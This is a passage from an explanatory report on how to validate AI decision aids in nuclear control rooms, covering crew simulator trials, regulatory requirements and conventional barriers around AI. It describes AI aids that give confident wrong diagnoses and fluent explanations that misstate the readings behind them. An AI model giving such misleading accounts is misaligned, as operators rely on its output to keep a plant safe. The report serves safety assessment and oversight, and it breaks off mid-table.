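Olkiluoto 3, a large Finnish reactor with a fully digital control room, had a test of this kind in 2019. *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes it. Six licensed crews each worked through two of four scenarios, with three crews per scenario. The 12 trials ran one a day, and each was planned to last three to six hours. The plant's suppliers hired two outside firms to plan and run the study, and preparation had begun in 2015.

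The scenarios ranged from normal operation to emergencies. Crews had to deal with smoke in the control room, failed digital controls and the loss of the electronic operating manual. The testers' general criteria for success were that the crew should not let the event escalate unexpectedly, damage major equipment or cause a significant delay. They also picked four to eight critical moments in each scenario and wrote down beforehand what the crew should do at each. Operators rated their workload on a tablet every 20 minutes.

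Situation awareness was the hardest to measure. Testers stopped each trial three times, took the operators to another room and asked what they and their colleagues would do next. Some operators described a broad goal, such as raising the power, while others named the next valve. Both answers could be right, so the testers struggled to tell whether the operators understood the situation in the same way. Pausing the trial slightly earlier or later could also change the answers. These problems matter for the leak example, where only the awareness question revealed that the supervisor was following an outdated diagnosis.

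The scenarios did not always convince the crews. One included a phone call that was meant to make them evacuate the control room, but they disagreed about how dangerous the situation was, so some wanted to leave very quickly and others not at all. Even so, the Finnish regulator used the results in judging whether the plant was ready to load fuel. Leitner and Miller do not give the number of discrepancies, so their paper is stronger evidence that the test is workable than it is of how many problems the test catches.

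The American company NuScale offers a closer parallel to AI, because its small reactors rely on more automation than existing plants do. The company planned to run 12 of them from one control room with six licensed operators. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it first tested this staffing plan in August 2016, when two crews each completed three demanding scenarios. The full validation followed in the summer of 2018. NRC staff examined the scenarios and test plan beforehand so that NuScale could correct any faults in the method.

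*Human Factors Engineering*, the NRC's safety evaluation of the design, records 22 participants. Nine had held licences at commercial nuclear plants, eight had other commercial or naval operating experience, and five were engineering graduates who had never operated a plant. NRC staff accepted this mix because it matched the people a future owner would probably recruit.

NuScale did not fully follow the rule on independent testers. It wanted some of its designers among the observers because they knew what the displays were supposed to achieve. The NRC agreed, with safeguards that included two independent observers, objective criteria for the most serious discrepancies and a permanent record of the observers' notes. This exception is easier to defend for the first plant of its kind than for an AI aid at an existing plant, where many qualified people had no part in the design.

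*Audit Summary Report for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power, LLC* (Chowdhury, 2019) describes how NRC staff then checked the results. The staff sampled 22 discrepancies, nine from the whole-system trials and 13 from the earlier verification checks. NuScale's final list of discrepancies had none of the highest priority, several of lower priority, and one that had changed category.

That discrepancy arose when two crews ran the same scenario and both failed a criterion for declaring an emergency, a formal step that has a 15-minute limit. The failure initially met the definition of a priority 1 discrepancy. NuScale moved it to priority 2, arguing that artificial features of the test had contributed and that the plant had stayed safe. NRC staff worried that crews might also fail to carry out the emergency plan in a more serious event. The staff checked that the displays gave operators the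 information they needed, ruled out the design as the cause and accepted better training as the remedy.

Nobody tested that remedy, because training would be the eventual plant owner's job and crews who returned for a second attempt would have known what the testers were looking for. NRC staff relied instead on experience at existing plants, which suggested that training was a reasonable way to deal with such failures. Each step is defensible, but the outcome is uncomfortable because both crews missed a limit that NuScale had set in advance, and the design went forward without a retest to show whether training would solve the problem. Better training could also be proposed as the remedy for almost any case in which a crew believed an AI aid's wrong diagnosis.

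NuScale did retest other changes. In one case it used two operators instead of five, because the other three would not use the altered display, and it stopped the scenario once the two had used the display. NRC staff also questioned NuScale's use of ratios to express time margins. An operator who uses half the available time has 15 minutes to spare if the limit is 30 minutes, but only 10 seconds if the limit is 20 seconds. NuScale showed that very few of the actions had such short limits, and that none of those were necessary for the plant's safe performance.

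For the AP1000, the NRC linked the validation to the licences of four planned American reactors, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Inspectors examined Westinghouse's verification and validation work in 2016 and found no violations. Another NRC inspection looked at the whole-system test that October. A clean inspection shows that a company did the work as promised, but not how well the crews performed.

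Two details of the AP1000 planning are useful for the leak aid. Westinghouse discussed a scenario about whether operators would recognize and isolate a burst pipe in a system that helps cool the reactor after shutdown. It also added detailed retest criteria to its *AP1000 Human Factors Engineering Integrated System Validation Plan* in 2010, years before the inspections. Deciding early what should happen after a failed test makes the failure harder to explain away.

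It is hard to say how typical these cases are. *Approaches to performance based evaluations of control rooms in the nuclear domain*, a review from the Spanish research centre CIEMAT, compares case studies by twelve characteristics, including their methods, measures and results. It draws mostly on conference papers and journal articles, because companies often keep their validation plans and results confidential. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how often the method finds a serious fault or misses one that later appears in service.

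Chemical plants seem to have no published equivalent. For instance, Yokogawa's accounts of its controller at the Japanese rubber plant do not describe any trials that tested crews against limits set in advance. The nuclear cases show that the method can work for complicated control rooms, but they involve conventional digital automation, so supporters still have to infer that it will work for an aid that learned its behaviour from data.

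### What US rules require in 2026

A regulator may not require this test, even if it accepts Bye's principle that requirements should not change with the technology. Section 53.730 of Part 53 covers the role of operators at advanced reactors, but its July 2026 text, in eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, does not use the term "integrated system validation".

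The section does require much of the groundwork. Applicants must explain how they have divided the safety functions between people and automation, and what each will do. Displays must show the plant's safety status and warn when readings approach their limits. If a plant needs operators to help control an accident, applicants must support the number and qualifications of its operators with human-factors analyses and assessments. Under the eCFR's definitions, a plant is in this group unless the NRC finds that its design meets specific criteria for doing without that help.

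How closely NRC staff examine all this depends on the plant. NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) gives them five steps for planning a review:

1. They describe the plant and what people do there.
2. They pick out features that may need attention because they matter to safety or because the industry has little experience with them.
3. They choose which of the applicant's human-factors activities to examine for those features.
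4. They select the standards to apply.
5. They assemble these choices into a review plan with methods, resources and a schedule.

Reviews of operating licences should normally cover three matters: how the applicant divides functions between people and machines, the staffing plan, and whether safety depends on particular human actions. Integrated system validation is instead on a longer list of activities from NUREG-0711, and under the guidance applicants do not have to carry out all of them. An AI that diagnoses leaks would probably attract reviewers' attention at the second step because it is new. At the third step, they could then decide that only crew trials would provide enough evidence.

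The NRC has a sensible reason for this flexibility. It wrote NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled reactors, and the same review could be excessive for a very small reactor that can reach a safe state on its own. It could also miss whatever is unusual about the new design. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) is firmer, arguing that regulators should at least keep the current human-factors rules and guidelines as new nuclear technology arrives. This argument is stronger for plants where people still have to diagnose faults under pressure, because a low estimate of risk may depend on those people doing well.

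A regulator can also approve a design before the control room is finished. When the NRC reviewed the US460, a later NuScale design, the human-factors design was incomplete, but staff found that the design process was sound and gave reasonable assurance that the finished version would comply. A sound process is weaker evidence than a trial with the final displays, and it would be weaker still for an AI aid whose behaviour depends on data its developers have yet to collect.

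The first leak-diagnosis aids are more likely to be installed in existing plants. For these plants, NUREG-0711 advises NRC staff to review a whole-system validation when a modification changes what operators do, makes their tasks more demanding, or affects displays and procedures in a way that could harm performance. Minor changes may not need one. An aid that suggests where a leak is coming from changes how operators diagnose faults.

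Yet the aid might reach the control room without such a review. Boring and colleagues observed in 2015 that American plants had concentrated their digital upgrades on equipment outside the safety systems, where upgrades did not need extensive changes to the plant's licence. A utility could try to install an advisory aid in the same way, and it would then largely choose its own tests. The designers of the Korean decision-support system already class it as a non-safety system, although operators would consult it about events as serious as a broken steam generator tube.

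## The case for changing the method because of AI

People who want to change the established test would keep most of it. They object that the test was developed for equipment that either works or breaks, while a learned model can work exactly as built and still give a crew a wrong answer.

The NRC has already checked its guidance against a technology that raised a similar concern: adaptive automation, which changes its own level of involvement. The research letter *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, 2020, RIL-2020-06) examined whether the agency's review manuals were adequate for reviewing such systems.

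### Lessons from adaptive automation

Adaptive automation takes over more of a task, or hands part of it back, while the plant is running. It might do so when the operator is overloaded or the task is going badly. Higgins and colleagues rated each relevant criterion in the manuals as sufficient, sufficient but improvable, or insufficient. Higgins and O'Hara had helped to write NUREG-0711, so they were partly assessing their own work.

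The manual has eleven subsections on choosing test conditions and running the whole-system test. After a preliminary look, the team saw implications in only two of them, on sampling and on performance measurement. They then rated the criteria in those two:

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of equipment failures | Sufficient | It already brings in failures of the adaptive system |
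| Sampling of operators' tasks | Sufficient | It already includes monitoring automation and taking over from it |
| Plant measures | Sufficient | Adaptive automation raises nothing new |
| Primary tasks | Insufficient | Operators' tasks change whenever the automation changes its share |
| Secondary tasks | Improvable | Operators interact more with the automation |
| Situation awareness | Improvable | Operators also need to know what the automation is doing |
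| Workload | Improvable | Changing roles and extra interaction add to the demands |
| Physical factors | Sufficient | Adaptive automation raises nothing new |

The conclusion about primary tasks applies most directly to AI. In the earlier example, operators have to check the leak-diagnosis aid's answer if it gives one and find the leak themselves if it doesn't. Testers therefore need two lists of required steps, and a rule for which one applies if the aid changes its answer halfway through. The point about situation awareness also applies, because the supervisor who held on to the aid's old diagnosis had lost track of both the aid and the plant.

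Reusing the favourable verdicts would be riskier. The criterion on equipment failures requires faults in sensors, controllers and communication links, which are all parts that can break. Testers could meet it by switching the aid off in one scenario, without showing a crew a wrong answer.

At least three of the nine subsections that the team set aside also need another look. The ones on test design, the simulator and the conclusions did not have to account for software whose answers vary from day to day, or that its developers might retrain a month after the test. Including these three, AI affects at least five of the eleven subsections.

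### Outputs that vary between runs

Repeatability has two meanings in the IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2025 guide that gives expert opinion and does not represent a consensus of the agency's member states. A model is repeatable in use if the same input always produces the same output, and repeatable in training if the same training set-up always produces the same result. A model can have either property without the other.

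Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they lack the first property unless their developers turn the randomness off. Suppose a language-model aid gives a misleading answer in one of every ten runs of the leak scenario. If three crews each run the scenario once, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that they all get good answers and the testers never see the misleading one.

Testers can deal with this before any crew arrives. They record the plant readings from a pilot run, ask the aid the same question fifty times and sort the answers. Fifty runs would almost certainly include an answer that the aid gives one time in ten. The testers can then decide which crews see the usual answer and which see the worst plausible one. A replayed answer stays realistic only while the plant follows the recording, so the aid has to run live once the crew starts shutting valves. The testers should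 save everything it displays from then on.

Developers often start training a neural network from random numbers, so two networks trained on the same data can make mistakes on different inputs. A successful crew trial is evidence about the particular network used in the simulator. Repeating the training, even with nothing else changed, produces a new component to compare with the old one.

### Confident errors

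Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* of "invisible failures", in which a language model lacks the relevant knowledge and gives a plausible but wrong answer. They want human experts to check for these failures. Such checks are sensible, but an expert with time to review an answer may catch an error that a busy crew would miss.

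This calls for putting seeded errors from the component tests into the crew trials. Testers would then record whether the crew noticed each error, how long that took, what they had done by then, and which reading revealed it.

Crews need to see correct advice as well. A crew that ignored the aid would do very well on a test that contained only wrong advice. The IAEA guide lists both over-reliance and under-reliance among the risks of AI tools, and a test needs both correct and wrong advice to detect them.

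It is hard to decide how many errors the aid should make in a test. If it is right 95% of the time, a realistic test would contain one error in twenty diagnoses, but many validations have far fewer than twenty scenarios. Testers therefore have to include errors more often than crews would meet them in service, which may make the crews unusually suspicious. Giving crews plenty of ordinary practice with the aid beforehand partly remedies this, because they then start the test with roughly the expectations they would have at work. Testers can use the trials with planted errors to study how crews recover from an error, and rely on component tests to estimate how often errors occur.

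### Fluent explanations

Under the NRC's existing design guidelines, as Higgins and colleagues quote them, operators should be able to ask automation for the basis of its recommendations. A conventional alarm system can show the rule it applied and the reading that triggered the alarm. A language model generates its explanation much as it generates its answer, so the explanation may cite a reading that doesn't support the diagnosis or leave out the one that mattered most.

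Higgins and colleagues judged these guidelines sufficient for adaptive automation, but a language model could appear to meet them with a well-written explanation that is false. Testers should therefore score the explanation separately from the diagnosis. They could also give several crews the same wrong diagnosis, some with an explanation and some without, and record which readings the operators open. If the crews with the explanation open fewer readings, they are probably relying on it instead of checking the diagnosis.

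Reading the text also takes time. The guidelines recommend an adjustable level of detail for long explanations, and the leak scenario would show whether a supervisor has time to adjust it. The IAEA guide recommends outputs that people who know the plant can understand immediately, without AI jargon. This should help crews use good advice, but a wrong diagnosis in control-room language is also harder to spot. Some advocates of change would also measure operators' trust before and after such an error.

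### Conditions outside the training data

Developers usually test a model on data that resemble its training data. The IAEA guide warns that a model that scores well on such data may not perform as well during rare events. It also lists undetected extrapolation as a risk, where the model produces an output for readings unlike any in its training data and nobody notices the mismatch.

When testers sample events for a system that uses AI, they can also vary how far each event lies from the training data. An event that is routine for a crew can be very different from those the model was trained on. For example, operators may have no trouble with a small leak that starts while one feedwater pump is out for maintenance, because they know about the pump from the handover briefing. A model that was not trained on this combination may wrongly attribute the low flow to the leak. Testers can find such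 events only if the developers tell them what the training data contained.

At least two scenarios should come from outside the data. In one, the aid detects that the readings are unfamiliar and withdraws its advice, and the testers measure how long the crew takes to start diagnosing the leak without it. The IAEA guide suggests telling operators to take control when a system reaches the edge of its tested range, but by then they may have relied on it for several minutes. In the other, the aid fails to detect the problem and gives a wrong answer. This case belongs in the test because the Korean accident-forecasting model's check for unfamiliar conditions let some bad forecasts through.

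### Failures that spread across functions

Planting one wrong answer on one screen may still make the test too easy. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that overly narrow or broad definitions of automation failure weaken research on how people respond to it. They review three aviation safety events that do not fit the narrow definition. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, summarize the three categories of automation-induced problems that Skraaning and Jamieson propose. Each suggests a different scenario for the leak aid:

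| Category | What goes wrong | Scenario for the leak aid |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | One part of the automation fails on its own | The aid's screen goes blank |
| Systemic failure | Equipment, logic or functions interact badly | One frozen radiation monitor misleads the aid, the alarm filter and the procedure software |
| Breakdown in human-automation interaction | The automation and the operators work badly together | The aid switches to a mode that ignores radiation readings, and the crew doesn't notice |

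The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how a test that looks reasonable can miss a systemic failure. The aircraft had an automatic system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to losing lift. As van Paassen and colleagues explain, designers and test pilots expected crews to deal with an MCAS failure by following an existing checklist. But the faulty sensor readings that triggered MCAS also caused other alarms and instrument errors. By the time MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots were already busy with several apparent problems. Testing the MCAS failure by itself would have left out much of what made it hard to handle.

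Functions can also work against each other while each follows its own logic. Van Paassen and colleagues discuss a fatal Turkish Airlines accident in which the automatic throttle wrongly entered its landing mode and cut the power while the autopilot kept flying the approach, so the aircraft lost speed.

A control room with several AI aids could have the same weakness. If the radiation monitors freeze at normal readings, the leak aid may report a leaking pipe, the alarm filter may rank the signs of a broken tube lower, and the procedure software may open the page for a pipe leak. The three tools would seem to the crew to confirm one another, although all three use the same bad data. Testers should therefore introduce some faults at the sensor and let the real software process the bad readings. The NRC's sampling criteria allow for such a scenario, but a tester who works through a list of individual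 failures could easily leave it out.

### Retraining and drift after approval

The IAEA guide gives an example of drift in a model that sorts a plant's staff reports by priority and severity. As new employees with different writing styles replace old ones, the model may become less accurate even though it has not changed. In a control room, ageing sensors or a replacement pump could similarly reduce a model's accuracy.

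The guide recommends periodic performance tests and checks on the incoming data. Testing a leak-detection aid requires simulated faults, because real leaks are so rare that years of uneventful service provide little evidence of whether it would still recognize one. The simulator must also match the current plant, including the new pump.

Models that keep training in service are even harder to validate, because they soon differ from the version that crews tested. The IAEA guide warns that such models can reinforce their own errors and calls for people to stay involved. For a control-room aid, it is simpler to ban learning in service, as proposed for the Korean decision-support system. Each change is then a separate update that someone can test.

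Repeating the whole crew validation for every update would discourage utilities from correcting known faults. Boring and colleagues suggest that a slight refinement to a well-established language model may need only limited checks to show that the model has not got worse. They don't define "slight", and the amount of altered code is a poor guide. It matters more to the crew which answers change and whether those changes affect what operators do.

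Suppose the leak aid has been in service for a year. Its developers keep 2,000 simulated faults for comparing versions, and the current version gets 1,900 of them right. The utility considers four updates separately:

| Update | Answers that change | Testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model moves to a new computer | None, and the delay stays the same | Automated checks |
| The developers retrain the model for a replacement pump | 15 wrong answers become right | Component tests, expert review and a briefing for crews |
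| The developers retrain it on a larger set of leaks | 65 wrong answers become right and 25 right answers become wrong | Crew trials of the affected events |
| The aid adds written explanations | None | Crew trials of the new display |

The third update cuts the aid's error rate from 5% to 3%, but it could make the crew perform worse. Of the 25 new errors, 18 involve a broken tube with the radiation monitors out of order. The old version diagnosed these cases correctly, and crews have learned in training that they can rely on the aid in this situation. The new version diagnoses a leaking pipe instead, with more than 90% confidence.

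The utility doesn't have to repeat the entire validation. Three crews could each run the frozen-monitor scenario and one event that the aid still diagnoses correctly. The crews should have experience with the old version, because newcomers would lack the habit that makes the new error dangerous. If the crews still isolate the right steam generator within 15 minutes of shutdown, the case for installing the update is much stronger. If they don't, the utility can keep the old version while the developers correct the new one.

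The fourth update needs crew trials even though the component scores are identical, because the new text may change how operators check a diagnosis. An update should also trigger crew trials if it delays the aid's advice enough to affect the crew's decisions, or changes when the aid withdraws that advice.

Developers should compare each update with both the last version that crews tested and the version now in service. Otherwise, ten updates could each pass as minor but together produce an aid that no crew has tested.

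### The guidance so far

GAINE is the most detailed attempt to organize this work for language models. Boring and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory presented it in July 2026. The framework divides a model's life into four phases: preparing data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it. In each phase, evaluators can verify the model against its requirements, validate that it does its job, or benchmark it against other models or earlier versions. They can do each automatically or with people, which gives 24 kinds of evaluation, though a low-risk tool may need only a few.

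The monitoring phase is the most useful part for a control-room aid. It includes automated requalification, expert reviews, audits of how people use the system and long-term tracking of its performance. Boring and colleagues also compared versions of a small language model for searching NRC documents and found that automated scores did not always agree with human evaluations. This supports testing with people, though searching documents is very different from handling a leak.

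GAINE grew out of an earlier framework for evaluating control rooms, which follows the phases of NUREG-0711. That framework called for integrated system validation at the end of the design process, and the corresponding human evaluation in GAINE is "user acceptance/workflow testing". Users can accept a tool and fit it into their work without showing that they would catch its errors in an emergency. GAINE helps developers decide what kinds of evaluation they need, but it sets no pass/fail limits for a crew.

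The NRC's work on autonomy is at an earlier stage. NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists RIL 2026-02, published on May 1, which concerns autonomous operation of advanced reactors. According to its title, it characterizes the human-factors topic and assesses technical needs, which is groundwork for guidance. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, written by researchers from the NRC and the laboratory, surveys expected designs. It does not judge whether the existing guidance is adequate, which it leaves to possible future reports.

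Progress has been slow on at least one known gap. In 2020, Higgins and colleagues found that two of the four criteria on dividing functions between people and machines were insufficient for adaptive automation. In late August 2026, the NRC's list still had no publication date for a letter on that subject.

The IAEA guide makes the most explicit connection between AI and the established test, integrated system validation, which it recommends by name. It also recommends that organizations find out before deployment how operators behave when they have sources of information besides the AI.

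The guide's other main suggestion is parallel deployment. The new tool runs for a time beside the accepted one, which remains the official source, while staff learn to use the AI and report problems with its display. The guide describes this as a safe environment in which failures would have no consequences. That is true if the operators can't see the AI's output, but then they can hardly become familiar with it. If they can see its diagnosis, it can influence them even though it isn't the official source. The trial period would also probably include no serious leak, so parallel deployment can add to simulator trials but can't replace them.

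### Additions to the old method

Supporters of the established test can accept nearly all of this and still argue that it adds to their method without replacing it. They can add scenarios with wrong AI answers and unfamiliar events, and measure whether crews notice the errors, using the same kind of simulator. The final element of NUREG-0711 covers monitoring human performance after a design enters service, and repeated checks of an AI aid could fit there.

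The reply is largely right. Neither GAINE nor the IAEA guide offers another way to find out whether a crew with an AI aid can keep a plant safe. The proposed changes also keep the main standard, which is that the crew must protect the plant within the time the safety analysis allows.

But the additions would take a lot of time. Six more scenarios for AI failures, each run with three crews, would add 18 trials to a validation the size of Olkiluoto 3's, which had 12. Testers could save time by combining a frozen sensor, an unfamiliar plant condition and a false explanation in one event, but if a crew then isolated the wrong steam generator, they would struggle to tell which of the three had misled it.

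## The case for not relying on the operator and the AI

No matter how many scenarios testers add, the AI may still give the crew a wrong answer that no test covered. Supporters of the fourth view want the plant to stay safe even if the crew believes that answer and acts on it. They therefore give the crew and the AI little or no credit in the main safety claim, and rely instead on conventional equipment that works independently of both.

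This is defence in depth, which the nuclear industry practised long before it had AI. Engineers assume that any single barrier may fail and work out what would then stop the accident. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC applied the principle to AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The regulators state in a disclaimer that the paper is neither requirements nor guidance, and they add that approval of an AI system in one country would not bind the other two. The paper is useful mainly as evidence of how three experienced regulators approach the problem.

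### Consequence and autonomy

The paper sorts AI systems along two axes. One is the significance of a failure for safety or security. The other is autonomy, which runs from AI that informs people's decisions to AI that acts with little or no human involvement. Together they give four regions:

| Region | Effect of an AI failure | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Minimal or none | People, with help from the AI | An assistant that searches maintenance records |
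| Two | Minimal or none | The AI, perhaps with supervision | The Purdue controller, which could only make small adjustments to one rod |
| Three | Potentially serious | People, with help from the AI | Software that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems |
| Four | Potentially serious | The AI, perhaps with supervision | AI-optimized control and protection algorithms |

The regulators supply the examples for regions three and four. They don't claim that the chart can put a number on risk.

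The label "advisory" is a poor guide to how much protection a plant needs. The three regulators separate region three from region four by whether people can check the AI's output within a reasonable time. The leak-diagnosis aid only gives advice, and a crew with an hour to deal with a small leak can compare its diagnosis with other readings, so it fits region three. A crew with 15 minutes and frozen radiation monitors may not be able to make that comparison, and the aid then belongs closer to region four even though it cannot move a valve.

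### The missing failure probability

Safety analysts estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each barrier fails. The three regulators point out that nobody yet has a method for estimating how likely an AI component is to fail. A cautious analyst would therefore assume that the AI fails every time the plant needs it, and check whether the other barriers are enough.

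The 1.47% limit from the Korean accident-forecasting study would hold in service only if real accidents and sensors resembled the simulated ones, and nobody can guarantee that for rare events.

The regulators go further and argue that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of their safety. This is probably too pessimistic for a frozen controller with a few inputs. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on trial discussions of AI with UK nuclear companies, ONR itself later said that models that perform a single task can be easier to validate. For example, a person can look at the same X-ray image as the model and check whether it shows a defect.

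By 2026, the position had changed little where an AI failure would have serious consequences. According to ONR's summary, research it commissioned found no suitable way to assure safety in such cases. The same research concluded that combining AI with other technology was workable for a wide range of nuclear uses. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the part of that research by the British safety consultancy Adelard, explains that analysts struggle to list the ways an AI could go wrong because developers rarely specify fully what it should do and its reasoning is opaque. It recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component.

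Adding an operator doesn't supply the missing number. The three regulators describe how an operator may stop monitoring an AI because it usually works well, and so no longer be an effective backup. The operator's chance of missing an error then depends partly on how well the AI has performed, so analysts can't simply multiply the AI's failure rate by the operator's.

### Simple barriers around a complicated component

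The regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse how it fails. If a utility uses AI, they suggest bounding its outputs and surrounding it with simple conventional equipment that prevents its unknown failures from causing harm. If every output that the conventional equipment lets through is safe, the safety claim can rest on that equipment.

This works well for a controller like the one at the rubber plant. Advice is harder to bound because even a diagnosis chosen from a short fixed list can be wrong.

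One answer is to check the diagnosis against the plant's water balance. Suppose the crew has shut down the reactor and cut the water supply to steam generator A, but A's level keeps rising. If the reactor's cooling system is losing eight kilograms of water a second and A is gaining about the same amount, a broken tube in A is the obvious explanation. A short program could make this comparison and flag any diagnosis that doesn't fit the result. The program would use no radiation readings, so the frozen monitors that caused the aid's error would not affect it.

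The check would be much weaker before shutdown. A large steam generator takes in hundreds of kilograms of water a second at full power, so a small error in the flow meters could hide the leak. Simple barriers also fail under some conditions, but engineers can work these out in advance.

A barrier may also catch only one kind of error. In one use that ONR discussed with industry, an AI picks out certain items of nuclear waste by sight, and a conventional gamma-ray detector checks the radioactivity of the items it picks. The model finds about 80% of the items it should, while the existing manual process has never sent waste to the wrong place. The detector should catch an item that the AI picked wrongly, but if it checks only the picked items, it can't catch one that the AI missed.

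The X-ray inspection of welds has a similar weakness. Under the plan, a radiographer would review every image in which the AI finds a serious defect but only a sample of the images it clears, so most of the defects it misses would go unreviewed. In a control room, the equivalent is an aid that shows nothing unusual while a leak grows. No one can check a diagnosis the aid never makes, so conventional alarms have to keep working independently of the AI.

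The three regulators also consider an AI that helps reactor operators make decisions, and acknowledge that no specific standard covers it. They would expect the utility to apply existing standards for control rooms and software, identify the gaps, and address the remaining risk through conventional equipment or further AI techniques. Adding more AI fits poorly with their preference for simplicity, and a second model trained on the same simulations may make the same mistakes as the first.

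### The RegLab exercise

RegLab, an international project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, brought regulators, plant operators and AI developers together to work through an example. The agency's *AI in nuclear operations* describes the two-day workshop, held in Toronto in October 2025 with about 30 participants from organizations in seven countries. The participants considered a hypothetical AI that would monitor many sensors in real time and detect departures from normal behaviour. It would be used to find faults early, manage changing risks, plan maintenance, and justify operating closer to the plant's limits.

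The participants wrote a mock safety case for this AI and examined it over two workshops. The case also covered security, safeguards and the environment. According to the agency's summary of their 2026 report, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that explainable AI is essential for supporting a safety case, but that explainability alone is insufficient where the safety implications are high. They also wanted high-quality, representative data and justifications that an auditor could check.

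The leak aid shows why an explanation may not be enough. Its explanation could accurately give normal steam-side radiation readings as the reason it chose a leaking pipe, even though the monitors were frozen. Someone or something outside the AI has to discover that the monitors are frozen.

RegLab's participants favoured several different barriers for this reason. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that these could include fixed rules or physics models that corroborate the AI's output, or using the AI only to supplement conventional analysis.

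The exercise did not test any software or crews, so its conclusion is expert judgement about a hypothetical system. That conclusion still carries some weight because the participants included vendors, who would have benefited if a good explanation had been enough. Slides on the NRC's website list AI in operational support and in preparing safety cases among the later topics.

The fourth purpose deserves more suspicion than the other three because the utility would be using the AI to remove part of the margin that protects the plant from the AI's mistakes. If a plant normally runs 10% below a pressure limit and the utility relies on the AI's monitoring to run it only 5% below, then when the AI misses a fault, the pressure has half as far to rise before it reaches the limit.

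### Rules that count on human oversight

Other rules rely more on the operator. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. AI that helps protect a power station would probably qualify. It is less certain that the leak aid would. Its maker could argue that a non-safety adviser is not a safety component, but the Act's definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. Chemical production is not on the list, so AI at a chemical plant is more likely to come under the Act as part of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

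These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 lets an operator reject a wrong diagnosis, but it does not require a trial of whether operators would do so with several alarms sounding. An operator who thinks the AI is right is also unlikely to press a stop button.

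*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) combines oversight with barriers. This voluntary guidance comes from nine security agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, so the guidance covers both chemical plants and power stations.

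CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They also ask for thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and even their own senses, which might mean listening to a pump that the AI reports as healthy.

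The agencies treat human oversight as a way to catch AI errors and keep operators in practice. They also warn that reliance on AI can reduce oversight and erode manual skills. Human oversight may therefore become a weaker safeguard as the AI improves, which is a good reason to keep the non-AI fallback.

### Harm from an AI with no safety role

The case for independent barriers is strongest at plants that don't need operators to bring an accident under control. At many existing reactors, though, the crew is one of the barriers. In the running example, no automatic system isolates the leaking steam generator. If the aid suggests a wrong diagnosis and the crew spends six minutes discussing it, the crew has only nine of its 15 minutes left, even though the utility may have classed the aid as a non-safety system.

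An AI can also make the barriers needed more often. The three regulators give the example of software that reviews turbine maintenance records and recommends dropping some of the work. Less maintenance could mean more unexpected turbine shutdowns, each of which could shut down the reactor and require its safety systems to act. The software doesn't interact with those systems, so an engineer who looked only at its direct effects might miss the risk.

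False alarms can have the same result. CISA and its partners advise owners to compare an AI's false alarms with the number of real events. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms for each real event. Suppose the leak aid reassesses the plant every hour and wrongly reports a leak in one assessment out of 1,000. It would give nearly nine false alarms a year, or about 88 for every real leak if a real leak occurs once in ten years. If the crew shut down the reactor for one false alarm in ten, it would cause almost one needless shutdown a year, but if it learned to ignore the alarms, it might also ignore the real leak.

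Loss of skill takes longer to appear. ONR and the companies it worked with concluded that safety cases must consider how reliance on AI will affect staff in the near and long term. They thought this especially important where people make the final decision or have to step in when the AI is unavailable, and both conditions apply to the leak aid.

### What crew trials still have to establish

Crews can also defeat a barrier, as the operators did at Three Mile Island. Suppose a different plant does have an automatic barrier against leaks, and that:

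- a dangerous leak occurs once in ten years;
- a crew using the aid mishandles one leak in ten;
- the barrier fails once in every 1,000 times that the plant needs it.

If the failures are independent, harm occurs at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. Even if the crew mishandled every leak, harm would occur once in 10,000 years.

If the crew switches off the barrier in one of every 20 mishandled leaks because the aid's diagnosis makes it seem unnecessary, harm occurs about once in 2,000 years. That is worse than the estimate that assumed the crew always got it wrong. Making the barrier itself more reliable would hardly help, because even an independent barrier works only if the crew leaves it on.

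Engineers can find many of these weaknesses before recruiting any crews. They could replace the operators in the plant simulator with a program that does whatever the AI recommends, including blocking safety equipment. If the plant stays within its limits despite a given wrong answer from the AI, the main safety claim does not depend on crews noticing that error. Engineers can run thousands of cases this way, but the cases cover only the errors and actions they have thought of. A real crew may respond to bad advice in some other harmful way.

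The cases in which the plant does not stay safe show where the safety claim still depends on people. Crew trials would then need to support at least four assumptions:

| Assumption in the safety case | What crew trials have to show |
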